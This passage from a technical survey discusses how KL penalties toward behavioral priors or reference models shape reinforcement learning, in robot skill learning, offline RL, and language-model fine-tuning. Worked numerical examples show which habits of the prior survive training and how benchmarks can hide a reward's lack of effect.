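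Singh and colleagues generated motion with partly random scripts and kept a trajectory only if it ended with a successful grasp or rearrangement, so they did not test poor data. Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) did, in *APC-RL*. In a maze with four possible goals, they trained PARROT on expert demonstrations for one goal and then rewarded it for reaching another. After 1.5 million steps, its success rate was 0%. In a car-racing game, they trained it on about 30,000 steps of mediocre human driving. An agent that learned from scratch reached the top score of about 900 after roughly 250,000 steps, while PARROT barely improved on the human average.

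Rietz and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable invertible prior is "hard to escape in practice". They add a policy without a prior and, in each state, choose between the policies by their estimated values. This method solved the maze in about 500,000 steps and reached the top racing score in about 30,000. All these results are averages over only three random seeds, but the gaps are large. The method needs more computation with each added policy, and they expect it to fail when several priors are all misleading and the reward is too sparse to reveal this.

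### Weighting the recordings by preference

Wang and colleagues instead improve the prior before reward training begins. They combined 601 expert trajectories from the simulated kitchen with 601 from a policy acting at random. A simulated teacher labeled 10% of them, or 120 trajectories, as structured or noisy. A classifier trained on these labels then estimated P(τ), the probability that the teacher would approve of a stretch of motion τ. The weighted prior is:

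p(a|s) ∝ p̄(a|s) · exp(ω(τ)/T), with ω(τ) = log P(τ)

Here a is a short sequence of actions, p̄ is the behavior in the raw data, and T is a temperature that controls how far the prior may move from that behavior. This is also the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with ω as the reward and T as the penalty weight. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so each stretch has weight P(τ)^(1/T), which is the classifier's probability when T = 1. If the classifier gives expert motion 0.99 and random motion 0.01, the random share of the training weight falls from 50% to 1% at T = 1. A poor classifier that gives 0.8 and 0.2 would leave 20% at T = 1, or 6% at T = 0.5.

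Wang and colleagues then trained the robot on six tasks of one to three chores each, with a learned reward. The simulated teacher compared stretches of motion and preferred whichever made more progress toward the finished state. Most tasks took 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six tasks, the robot with the weighted prior eventually matched an oracle, SPiRL given only expert data and the true reward. With an unweighted prior and the same kind of learned reward, the robot solved none of the six.

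This result is much worse than that of Pertsch and colleagues, whose robot still stacked two blocks with half-random data. The two studies used different tasks and rewards, and Pertsch and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand. Training differences may also matter. The policy loss in Wang and colleagues' paper includes the standard bonus for random behavior but no KL penalty toward a state-dependent skill prior. If their code matches that loss, the random data hurt performance through the decoder, and nothing steered the policy toward the useful skills.

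Random motion is also easy to distinguish from kitchen work, which is probably why 120 labels were enough for the classifier. If the experts always set the kettle down too hard, the teacher would still label their trajectories structured, and the habit would keep its full weight in the prior. The comparison of weighted and unweighted priors used three random seeds, and no real person provided labels at either stage. The comparison is good evidence that removing junk from the recordings matters, but weak evidence that people could remove subtler flaws the same way.

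### When the prior's variance collapses

Better recordings do nothing for states that nobody recorded. That is where the variance of Rudner and colleagues' neural priors collapsed. For two bell curves, the KL divergence of the policy from the prior is:

KL = log(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²) / (2σ0²) − 1/2

The policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior has μ0 and σ0. Suppose the policy has a spread of 0.1 and its mean is 0.3 away from the prior's:

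| Prior's spread σ0 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.03 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 497 |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, a divergence of 497 nats subtracts about 50 points of reward, on tasks where the reward for success may be one point. These figures are for a single motor. The simulated hand in the experiments has 28 degrees of freedom, and if the prior treats motors as independent, their divergences add up.

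The collapse occurs because cloning fits the prior only to the demonstrated states and leaves its variance elsewhere to the network's extrapolation. To confirm that the variance causes the harm, Rudner and colleagues took a prior whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance, the gradients exploded and learning slowed or failed. Even smaller values caused arithmetic overflow.

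All of the paper's neural priors failed even though their variance had a floor of about 0.01. The floor caps the penalty but leaves the prior equally confident everywhere, so the prior still pulls the robot toward guesses in unfamiliar states. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action by comparing the current state with every recorded one. By construction, its variance is small near the demonstrations and large far from them. On the door-opening task, with 25 demonstrations, the robot reached 90% success within 100,000 steps, a quarter of the steps the best earlier method needed. Another test compared priors with the same mean actions but different variances. The trained robot succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance,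 but with variances from neural networks its success rate never exceeded 20% and later declined. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because it rules out better mean actions as the explanation.

The added training time grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 recorded steps, a round of training on a simulated running robot took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47. But Rudner and colleagues got equally good results on this robot from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, so a small dataset may be enough.

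They tested priors over single actions, but SPiRL's skill prior is also a neural network that outputs a bell curve, and it has no safeguard against the same collapse in variance. SPiRL's automatic rule for adjusting α could make the problem worse, because a few states with tiny variances would push the average divergence above the target, and the rule would then raise α in every state.

### Losing a good prior

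Given these problems, a developer might prefer to start from the clone and drop the penalty. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *XQCfD* on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, most of them with 200 expert demonstrations. In six, the robot unlearned the cloned behavior completely and never recovered. Removing the penalty did no harm in the other five, where the clone rarely succeeded and the robot therefore had little performance to lose.

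Unlearning happens because the value estimate is poor when training starts. The clone's actions don't score highest under that estimate, so training changes them. Palenicek and colleagues trained the value estimate on the demonstrations beforehand, but this was not enough to prevent the losses. Their comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit somewhat, because the runs without the penalty used the standard bonus for random behavior instead, which pushes the policy away from a precise clone.

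They also replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that needs less compute. Its final layer uses random periodic features, which make its predictions less certain far from the demonstrations. This network clearly beat an ordinary one on six of the 11 tasks. Only one task needed both this network and the penalty.

The best penalty weight depended on how good the clone was. On two tasks where the clone succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, a lower weight worked better. Across a range of weights, lower ones caused a larger initial drop in performance but allowed more improvement later. A developer should therefore measure the clone's success rate before choosing a weight. Palenicek and colleagues tested only expert demonstrations, so their results show how a penalty preserves skill but provide little evidence about how it preserves bad habits.

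### Preference tuning of diffusion policies

Many newer robots use a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and removes it over many steps until a sequence of actions remains. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) tuned such policies with learned rewards. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A human annotator compared 1,024 pairs of states and rated states lower when the robot's tip was inside a forbidden area. The reward covered only this preference, so the robot's ability to do the task had to come from the prior.

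The penalty weight determined how much of that ability the robot kept. With a large weight, the robot hardly changed its routes, while with a small one it followed the preference but became much worse at the task. At the chosen setting, success fell from 98% to 90%, and an average run took 120 steps instead of 58 because the robot had to go around the area. In block stacking, two preferences agreed with the task, and success rose from 88% to 92% when the reward favored centered blocks and to 96% when it favored aligned ones. The final distance between block centers shrank from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm.

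The exact divergence between two diffusion policies is difficult to compute, so Chen and colleagues penalize the sum of the divergences at each noise-removal step. This sum is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so an auditor can put it into the probability bound and still get a valid, though perhaps loose, limit.

Some methods tune the policy directly on preferences, without a learned reward. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, using a forward KL penalty to keep the policy from producing actions unlike those in the data. They report better alignment with preferences than earlier methods. Forward KL, KL(π0‖π), is an odd choice for that purpose, since it does little to prevent rare actions.

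### Reward training of large robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *STARE-VLA* lists three ways to adapt one to new tasks: imitation, preferences and reinforcement. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use reinforcement because the quality and coverage of demonstrations still limit these models, despite their size.

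Much of this training does not penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed prior. The objective in *PF-RL* (2026) is expected reward alone. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO, in their basic form, as limiting how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. Many small updates can still carry the policy far from where it began. For example, if a Gaussian policy keeps its spread and each update shifts its mean in the same direction by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, then after 100 updates the mean is 14 standard deviations from its starting point, a divergence of 100 nats. An auditor who sees "KL" in the training code should check which policy the divergence is measured from.

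*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reversed KL penalty, KL(π0‖π), that pulls a model called OpenVLA toward a frozen copy of its original version. The paper compares this with a simpler alternative, in which the model keeps imitating the original demonstrations during reward training.

A model trained without the penalty can still inherit flaws, because it begins as a clone and can learn only from what it tries. The reward can also pass on habits. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) rewards failed attempts for their progress, measured against the model's own successful attempts. If all the successes share an awkward detour, an attempt that skips it may appear to have made less progress.

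### Covering what the demonstrator might do

When a robot can learn only from what it tries, the actions its clone never takes matter as much as the clone's habits. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove that plain cloning can leave gaps that reward training never closes. In the simplest case, a clone copies observed frequencies, so it gives zero probability to any action it has not seen. In some tasks, a clone trained on too few demonstrations will, at least half of the time, exclude an action that the agent needs. No number of practice runs with that clone will then reveal the action.

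Adding the same amount of noise everywhere would close the gaps, but it spoils the clone in states where the demonstrations were plentiful and right. Wagenmaker and colleagues add noise where the data are thin. If the demonstrator could be any policy with equal probability, the expected policy given the data is:

π(a|s) = (times the demonstrator took a in s + 1) / (visits to s + number of possible actions)

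Suppose a demonstrator had five possible actions in a state and took the same one on all ten visits. Plain cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. The formula gives it 73% and each of the others 7%. After 1,000 visits with the same choice, the formula gives it 99.6% and each of the others 0.1%. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a little of the formula's policy into the plain clone. They prove that the mixture satisfies the same performance guarantee as the clone and that its coverage is close to the best possible for a policy with that guarantee.

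Real robots rarely visit exactly the same state twice, so counting doesn't work. Wagenmaker and colleagues train several networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ in each recorded state. They then add noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and train a diffusion policy on the result.

They tested the policies with best-of-N sampling at each step, ranking the actions by estimated value. After 1,000 practice runs, the more careful method had a success rate of 74% on a lifting task, 75% on moving a can, and 52% on fitting a square nut, compared with 59%, 70% and 45% for plain cloning. Noise of a fixed size achieved 62%, 78% and 48%, so the more careful method was clearly better on lifting, slightly better on the nut, and worse on the can.

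Wagenmaker and colleagues rely on disagreement between networks, which Rudner and colleagues found unreliable. Their method is compatible with that finding because it measures disagreement only in recorded states, where each network has at least some data. In states far from any recording, their policy still extrapolates like any neural network, so a developer who used it as the prior in a KL penalty could encounter the same collapse in variance.

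## Training a policy from a fixed dataset

An offline agent depends more heavily on its prior than an agent that can practice, because it can't correct a wrong guess about an action by trying it.

### How one overestimate spreads

Offline methods learn a value estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. For each logged step, training moves the estimate towards:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the logged reward, s′ is the logged next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The action a′ is the one the current policy would take in s′. If the log doesn't contain that action, the network has to extrapolate its value.

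The policy will favor actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose ten actions missing from the dataset are all worth 0 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5, and the policy will pick that action. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li et al., 2023) explains that the update then carries the error back to earlier states, until the estimates are far too high everywhere. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10.

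### Two places for the penalty

Wu and colleagues built a framework called behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC) to compare ways of preventing this. Its main variants penalize divergence from the logged behavior, but they differ in where they subtract the penalty. If D(s) is the divergence between the policy and the prior in state s, training alternates between two steps:

- Value step: move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β · D(s′)]
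- Policy step: maximize Q(s, a) − β · D(s)

The value-penalty version uses both formulas as written. The policy-only version drops the β term from the value step, so its estimates leave out penalties that the agent will incur later. Suppose two routes earn the same reward, but one passes through a state where the logged policy wastes steps, and crossing it efficiently means diverging from that policy by 2 nats. At β = 0.5, the value-penalty version values that route about one point lower, while the policy-only version values both routes equally.

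For each of four simulated robots, Wu and colleagues took a half-trained policy and logged a million steps at each of five noise settings. Averaged over the five datasets, the scores were:

| Robot | Half-trained policy | Clone of the log | No prior | KL in policy step only | KL in both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | −918 | 2,233 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 5,883 | 6,074 | 6,169 |
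| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 453 | 2,040 | 2,389 |
| Walker | 1,439 | 1,205 | 140 | 2,860 | 3,096 |

Without a prior, training failed on three of the four robots, once with estimates so large that they overflowed. With a KL penalty in both steps, the agents scored 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as the half-trained policy. Three other divergence measures did about as well. The value penalty was usually slightly better than the policy-only penalty but more sensitive to its settings.

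These gains depend on tuning that a real offline project could not do. For each method and robot, Wu and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the best combination. A hospital, for example, can't test 30 policies on patients. The learned value estimates predicted actual performance too poorly to replace these tests.

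Adjusting the penalty weight β automatically did not help either. BEAR, an earlier method, raises β whenever the divergence exceeds a target. In these experiments the policy almost never met the target, so β kept rising, and a fixed β did slightly better.

During testing, the agents drew ten actions from the trained policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value. This best-of-N sampling (N = 10) can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under the trained policy. An auditor who measures only the trained policy's divergence from the behavioral prior will therefore underestimate how far the agent diverges in use.

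### Why one penalty weight fails on uneven data

Logs are often more consistent in some states than in others. Suppose that in state W, 90% of the data show a bad action with value 0 and 10% show a good action with value 1. In state N, 99% show a safe action with an estimated value of 1. The remaining 1% show a dangerous action, and the network wrongly estimates its value at 2. The formula for the optimum gives:

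| Penalty weight β | Good action in W | Dangerous action in N |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, untrained | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% |

No value of β works well in both states. Each of the two rarer actions scores one point higher than its alternative, so any given β multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, exp(1/β). The good action's odds started at 1 to 9 and the dangerous action's at 1 to 99, so the good action's odds are always 11 times the dangerous action's. If the dangerous action's probability must stay below 5%, the good action's can't exceed 37%. Using β = 0.2 in W and β = 1 in N would solve the problem, but the developer would have to know which state is which.

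Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (this Singh is not the one who led *Parrot*). In their driving example, nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people merge onto highways in many ways, some of them dangerous. A good policy should do what most drivers do at the light but copy only the best drivers at the merge.

They built a maze with the same property. In its narrow hallways, every logged move led towards the goal. In its wide rooms, about 80% of logged moves led away from the exit. They then trained agents with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method that lowers the estimated value of each action by:

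α · (π(a|s) / π0(a|s) − 1)

This penalty grows with the ratio of the probabilities, so it restrains rare actions more than KL does. In the W and N example, an α that raises the good action to 94% raises the dangerous one to only 10%. But α is still the same in every state, and CQL failed in the maze at every penalty strength Singh and colleagues tried. The agent copied the aimless moves in the rooms when the penalty was strong and hit the walls in the hallways when it was weak.

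They also proved a general version of this result. They measure unevenness by how much the policy's divergence from the prior varies between states, giving more weight to states that are rare in the data. When unevenness is high, even the best single penalty weight guarantees either little improvement over the logged behavior or little safety.

### Support constraints

Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, approximates a support constraint, which penalizes only actions missing from the log. It trains a second model to find actions that are common in the log but have low estimated values. CQL normally raises the values of all logged actions, and ReDS uses the second model to cancel this increase for the poor ones. The policy then incurs little penalty for avoiding poor actions that are common in the log, but still incurs a large one for taking unlogged actions. Policies trained with ReDS reached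 the goal of the maze 80% of the time.

On larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, ReDS helped most when the data were most uneven. Singh and colleagues measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the divergence across states. It was 18 in their "noisy" datasets, 9 in their "biased" ones, and 2 in the standard maze data. On the noisy datasets, ReDS scored 73 on the medium maze and 53 on the large one, compared with 55 and 42 for CQL. On the biased datasets, ReDS scored 74 and 45, compared with 73 and 50 for CQL.

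The same pattern appeared when a robot arm had to sort two objects into separate bins. The logged policies grasped well but often dropped objects in the wrong bin. ReDS raised success from 6% to 23% on the harder and more uneven version of the task, while both methods succeeded 31% of the time on the easier version. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the researchers chose which version of each policy to report by testing it on the task, so the absolute figures are optimistic.

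Wu and colleagues briefly tried support constraints and found no clear benefit. Singh and colleagues' later measurements suggest that this is because standard benchmark logs come from policies that are about equally random in all states, so one penalty weight works for all of them.

ReDS does not fully solve the problem in state N. It uses the value estimates to identify which common actions are poor, and in N those estimates are wrong. It would classify the safe action as poor and lower its value. Only the rest of the CQL penalty, at half its usual strength, would keep the dangerous action's value down.

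### Borrowing actions from nearby states

Ran and colleagues' method, PRDC, relaxes the constraint further. For each state and proposed action, it finds the nearest state-action pair in the whole log and pulls the policy towards that pair's action. A setting determines how much differences between states count in the distance. The method reduces to cloning if they count heavily, and allows any logged action in any state if they count for almost nothing.

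In one test, an agent had to walk right along a line of 102 cells to reach the goal. In the hardest dataset, 99% of the logged moves in odd-numbered cells and all of those in even-numbered cells went left. PRDC still learned to walk right everywhere, by using the rare rightward moves logged in neighboring cells. A standard method with a cloning penalty failed on this dataset, and even on an easier one it learned to walk left in every cell.

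PRDC also had the best score on 13 of 18 tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of logged data on which an expert policy scores about 100. On one hopping dataset, PRDC scored 100 and the method with the cloning penalty scored 59. On a medium-sized maze, they scored 83 and 0.

Borrowing an action from a nearby state is easy in the line of cells, because the same action is right in every cell. Near a cliff, a step that is safe a meter further back could be fatal. Ran and colleagues derive their guarantees by assuming that values and logged behavior change smoothly from state to state. That assumption is least plausible in the states where safety matters most.

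PRDC also ignores how often an action occurs in the log. A single recorded instance makes the distance zero, so in state N the dangerous action would receive no penalty, and the agent would always choose it.

### Refining the reference policy

Another approach is to use a better prior. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first tested how much the quality of the prior matters. They cloned the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories in each of four datasets, and used each clone as the prior for the same training algorithm. The agent with the best prior clearly beat the agent with the worst on every dataset, and each agent did at least about as well as its own prior.

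Hu and colleagues' method starts with a policy cloned from the whole log, trains a new policy with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone, makes the new policy the reference, and repeats. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, this process approaches the best policy that uses only logged actions. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In two small grid worlds, the method matched the best achievable policy over a range of penalty weights.

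Running more rounds weakens the penalty. If the value estimates stay fixed, five rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.2, so in the W and N example they produce the same 94% and 60%. The method can do better than one round at a small β only if the estimates improve between rounds.

With neural networks, pure repetition was unstable, probably because errors from each round accumulated. Hu and colleagues restored stability by measuring a share 1 − λ of the penalty against the original clone. If the estimates are fixed, repeated rounds settle at the policy that an ordinary penalty of (1 − λ) · β would produce. At β = 1 and λ = 0.8, this is again the policy for β = 0.2.

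### Reweighting trajectories

Wang and colleagues weighted robot recordings by a teacher's approval. Developers with logged rewards can weight trajectories by reward instead. The simplest version keeps only the best 10% of trajectories. Singh and colleagues report results on six standard datasets of simulated running and hopping. A policy cloned from all the data averaged 49 points, and one cloned from the best 10% averaged 82. CQL and ReDS, which use value estimates, averaged 87 and 92. On these datasets, filtering achieved most of the improvement over cloning all the data without any value estimates.

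As with Wang and colleagues' weighting, a habit shared by the best trajectories remains. Selection by reward also favors lucky trajectories. If the dangerous action in N usually leads to high reward and occasionally causes a disaster, a small log may contain only the high-reward cases, and reweighting will make the action more common. Long tasks are also difficult because there may be no single trajectory that does everything right. Methods with value estimates can combine the good first half of one trajectory with the good second half of another.

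The table compares the methods in the two example states, assuming the value estimates stay fixed:

| Method | Good action in W | Dangerous action in N |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 23% | 3% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 94% | 60% |
| CQL's penalty, α = 0.054 | 94% | 10% |
| Nearest data point | 100% | 100% |
| Refined reference, five rounds at β = 1 | 94% | 60% |
| Support constraint with a 5% threshold | 100% | 0% |

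The threshold works only because the good action is ten times as common as the dangerous one. If both had a probability of 1%, no method that relies on these probabilities and value estimates could distinguish a rare good action from a rare mistake whose value is overestimated.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

All these methods assume that the reward contributes something. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the logged rewards with zeros, with random numbers, and with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then measured the trained agents with the true reward. These are some of their results for ATAC, an algorithm that assumes the worst about whatever the log does not cover:

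| Dataset | Logged behavior | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

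On the first dataset, agents trained with any of the wrong rewards did better than those trained with the right one. This is because an episode stops when the hopper falls, so the long trajectories in the data are those in which it stayed upright, and they have the highest scores. An agent that avoids leaving the data has to avoid falling, whatever reward it is trained with. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

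Pessimism about actions outside the data can outweigh even a reward for failing. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Continuing forever then gives a total discounted reward of −100. ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −200, so leaving the data can look worse than staying within it forever.

The HalfCheetah robot cannot fall and all its episodes have the same length, so staying within the data favors no particular behavior. Wrong rewards therefore do real damage when the dataset mixes good and mediocre policies. With purely expert data, the reward hardly matters, because any policy that stays within the data performs well. Varied data reduce robustness to wrong rewards, since they leave more ways to survive without doing the task.

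Some algorithms don't plan far enough ahead to show this instinct. With a constant reward, the KL-penalized optimum is the prior. IQL, an algorithm that learns its policy by weighted cloning, nearly matched that prediction on the first dataset, scoring 53.1 with zero reward compared with 53.3 for the clone. On the walker data, CQL scored 81 with the true reward but 15 or less with the wrong ones.

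Two choices by Li and colleagues made the wrong rewards look better than they would in practice. They removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training with wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could fall and still stay within the data. They also used the true score to tune each algorithm's pessimism separately for every dataset and reward, which gave the agents some information about the real task.

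### Benchmarks that do not test the reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) were looking for ways to test learned rewards. They trained agents on 17 standard datasets with the true reward and with uninformative substitutes, such as zero or the dataset's average reward at every step. On 12 of the 17, agents trained with the best substitute scored below those trained with the true reward by less than 20% of the gap between the true reward's score and the lowest score in the comparison. The reward mattered most in two mazes and a traffic simulation, where the data contained random behavior or trips to many different goals.

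Some of the 12 are weak evidence. Training on expert data for HalfCheetah evidently went badly with any reward, since even the true reward produced a score of only 468, compared with 4,096 on half-trained data. A positive constant reward also isn't neutral in a task that ends when the robot falls, because the agent collects more reward the longer it stays upright. On half-trained Hopper data, training with the average reward produced a score of 1,193, compared with 964 for zero reward and 1,152 for the true reward.

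Even so, these results show how a benchmark can make a learned reward look better than it is. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on simulated preferences and rescaled the scores so that the true reward scored 100. On the same hopper data, their best learned reward scored 94, but a constant reward scores about 104.

### When the prior should do the work

The survival instinct is useful when the data are a better guide to safety than the reward is. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some policy can remain in them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them, whatever the reward. They tested this on 16 simulated navigation tasks by deleting every step marked unsafe and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized safety algorithm for each task,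 chosen after the fact. But ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six on the four tasks that involved moving in circles, so filtering the data does not guarantee safety in practice.

The same effect is a problem when a developer takes a good score as proof that the learned reward captures what people want. The reward may have no effect while the prior is strong, then cause problems when the developer reuses it with a smaller β, a more varied log or online practice. A strong prior also limits what a better reward can fix. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the data with new rewards cannot easily correct its social biases. If a bank's clerks refused nearly every applicant from one neighborhood, the log will contain hardly any approvals from that neighborhood for a fairer reward to reinforce.

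Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check. A simple measure of the reward's contribution is the score with the real reward minus the best score with a wrong one. For ATAC in the table above, this difference is −9 on the first hopper dataset, 24 on the hopper data from many policies, and 45 on the mixed HalfCheetah data. A developer can do the same subtraction for a learned reward, but needs an independent measure of success. The developer should not use that measure to tune the runs with wrong rewards.

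A stronger test is to ask for behavior that the log hardly contains. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each lasting 200 steps, and trained reward models on preferences for different behaviors. When the preference was for keeping the pole upright and in view, the policy did so for 111 steps per run, compared with 23 in the log. When the preference was for spinning the pole counterclockwise, it did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the log. Both policies were trained on the same log, so the difference in behavior had to come from the reward.

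## Choosing the reference model and penalty for a language model

Developers of language models can choose their prior, unlike a hospital that is limited to its existing log. Their choice of reference model, how strongly they penalize departures from it, and whether they replace it during training all affect which flaws remain after fine-tuning.

### Which model serves as the reference

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. This model's habits come largely from whoever wrote the examples. Some reasoning projects skip supervised fine-tuning and use the base model as the reference, though its responses are more varied and less coherent.

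The penalized optimum depends on the reference model, not on the model that training starts from. Suppose a condescending tone appears in 20% of a base model's answers and 2% of the fine-tuned model's, and the reward doesn't depend on tone. If the base model is the reference, training that reaches the optimum ends with the tone in 20% of answers, even if it starts from the fine-tuned model. Real runs stop before the optimum, so the starting model also affects the result.

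A reference can also carry habits from another model. In the Nvidia report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The small model put its final answers in a mathematical box even when the prompt asked for a different format, so it did badly on simple algebra puzzles. Reward training fixed this easily because the grader marked the habit down and the penalty weight β was tiny.

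### Setting the penalty weight

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β when a program checks the answers, and uses β = 1 only as a stress test. Liu and colleagues used 0.0001.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at β = 0.04 the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(25), or about 72 billion. A right answer with a prior probability of one in a billion would end up at about 99%, so the penalty preserves almost none of the reference's wrong answers. It does preserve the mix among right answers, since they all earn the same reward. If a third of the reference's correct proofs are needlessly long, a third of the trained model's will be too. At β = 0, every mix of right answers is equally optimal, so the mix depends on the course of training.

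The effective penalty can also differ from the stated β, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to the same prompt. If half the responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. If only one in 16 is right, it acts like about 0.01. The penalty is therefore weaker on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

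A developer who wants to preserve only the mix among right answers can penalize just the changes to that mix. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits KL(π0‖π) into three parts: the change in the share of right answers, the change in the mix among right answers, and the change in the mix among wrong ones. Its method, CoKL, penalizes only the second. At the optimum, the model gives only right answers, in exactly the reference's proportions, so it also keeps the needlessly long proofs. In practice, CoKL relies on a store of right answers that the reference gave before training, so it preserves nothing on prompts where the reference gave none.

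### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates. K1 is log(π/π0) at each token, and K3 is the estimate that GRPO uses. Both average to the true divergence. Code can subtract the estimate from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, where training differentiates it. The placement changes the penalty's effect:

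| Estimate and place | Effect on average | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable, highest scores |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Reversed penalty at each token | Stable, lower scores |

Adding K1 to the loss has no effect on average, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and so the gradient of log π averages to zero.

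Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on competition mathematics. At β = 0.05, using the K1 estimate in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised Qwen2.5's scores by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science, which was not part of the training. Llama 3.1's scores rose by 16% on mathematics and 4% on college science. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends putting the penalty in the reward and recording which estimate a run used.

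This record matters to an auditor because the formula for π* applies only to runs with K1 in the reward. With K1 in the loss, the penalty doesn't work, even if the configuration file lists β = 0.1, and the model resembles the prior only because it started there. K3 in the loss is weak against rare actions, as the reversed penalty is.

Some developers use a penalty mainly for stability. In large runs, the copy of the model that generates responses often lags several updates behind the copy in training. The weight that Zhang and colleagues found missing from GRPO's penalty matters when this happens. At lags of 5 to 20 updates, Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a β of 0.005, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

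### Resetting the reference

As a model improves, it moves away from a fixed reference and the penalty grows. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty eventually dominates the objective. To counter this, the later method ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

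Liu and colleagues used such resets in a sequence of eight runs. Scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply when they extended the first run without a reset, but validation scores kept rising when they reset and continued with the same settings. Later resets often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt. Since every reset also cleared the optimizer, the experiments don't show how much the new reference contributed.

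Resets weaken the hold of the original prior. As in the offline case, i rounds at penalty weight β have the same optimum as one round at β/i. In the earlier three-action example, four rounds at β = 1 raise flaw C from 8% to 23%, and ten rounds bring it down to 3%. Resets can also add flaws to the prior. In the third run, Liu and colleagues' model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. If a developer resets at such a moment, the penalty will start to protect the repetition. (Liu and colleagues changed the reward to penalize responses that didn't end properly.)

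The reported divergence also returns to zero at each reset, so an auditor who wants to use the probability bound has to measure the divergence from the original model.

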